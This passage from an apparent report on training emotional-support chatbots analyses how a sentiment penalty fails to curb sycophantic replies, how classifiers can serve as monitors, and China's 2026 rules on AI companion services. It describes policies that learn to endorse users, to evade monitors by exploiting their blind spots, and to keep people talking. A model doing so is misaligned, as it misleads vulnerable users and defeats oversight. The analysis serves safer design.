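A sentiment model trained on tweets turns the user's message and the reply into vectors, and their similarity is the cosine between them. Replies with a similarity below 0.3 get no penalty, so the policy gets no extra reward for replying in the opposite mood. Jiao and colleagues offer 0.1 and 0.3 as a theoretical baseline and report no experiments with any values.

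The penalty can't exceed 0.07, which at a β of 0.1 at most halves the odds of a reply. It also depends on mood, which the endorsing and candid replies share. If both have a similarity of 0.9 to the man's message and the other two replies stay below 0.3, the best policy still endorses him 74 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent without the penalty. The cheerful reply becomes slightly more likely because its mood differs from his.

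The same problem could be worse for the woman whose mother died on Tuesday. The penalty would probably apply to "I'm so sorry" but not to "That's wonderful news!" Jiao and colleagues recognise that a model trained for emotional neutrality may respond insensitively to acute distress. They propose strict overrides for crises and a classifier that switches the agent between a warm mode and a "stoic" mode. But the stoic mode is for users in high emotional arousal, who could include this woman.

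A related proposal in the same paper, which looks more promising, has a language model compare two replies and choose the one that separates feelings from facts and encourages the user to solve the problem. This method judges the reply's content, so it can distinguish the candid reply from the endorsing one. It is also untested and would need the same checks as any other scorer.

### The classifier as a monitor

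A developer can also take the sentiment or empathy classifier out of the reward and use it only to monitor the policy. Training no longer pushes the policy towards the classifier's mistakes. A constant bias also matters less, because a review classifier that scores every sad reply too low can still detect that replies to sad messages have become more cheerful.

Suppose the developer runs VADER on 500 replies to bad news at every check. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, a change of 0.1 in the average score from one check to the next is about four standard errors, and someone should read the replies. The developer can also use an empathy classifier to check for the opposite fault, where sympathetic phrases start to appear in answers about spreadsheets. An automatic alarm can halt a run overnight, when nobody is reading the replies.

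A classifier used only as a monitor doesn't train the policy, so the developer needs another training signal, such as imitation of good replies, which worked well enough for the self-attachment chatbot. The monitor also becomes less useful if the developer keeps adjusting the training until the classifier stops flagging problems, because this selects for policies whose problems it misses.

### Emotional reliance and China's rules

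These corrections don't address harm that builds up over weeks. In RLVER, a simulated user leaves after at most ten turns and never returns, so neither the reward nor the log shows whether people begin to depend on the agent. Return visits are a poor measure of benefit because sycophantic replies also made people more willing to return.

Before release, a developer can test how the agent replies to messages from users who are withdrawing from other people. For example, a user might write that they have cancelled on their friends again because the agent is easier to talk to. Raters then judge whether the reply supports those friendships or encourages the user to rely on the agent instead. Only a study of real users can measure how the agent affects them. For adolescents, Jiao and colleagues suggest a questionnaire on emotion regulation, given before and after a period of use and again later.

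China has had specific rules for services of this kind since 15 July 2026. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) names users' emotional dependence among the growing risks behind the rules. According to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), Article 2 covers services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists safety assessments, measures against addiction and extra protection for minors and elderly users among the requirements. The rules do not cover ordinary customer service.

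Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* classifies Article 10 as a design requirement, and its *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* reports that Article 19 requires a convenient way for users to leave. An easy exit does little good if training has taught the agent to talk people out of using it. If a developer rewards an agent for longer conversations, as Jaques and colleagues did in 2019, keeping people talking is one of the agent's design aims. Anyone assessing such a service should therefore ask for the reward function as well as the finished product.
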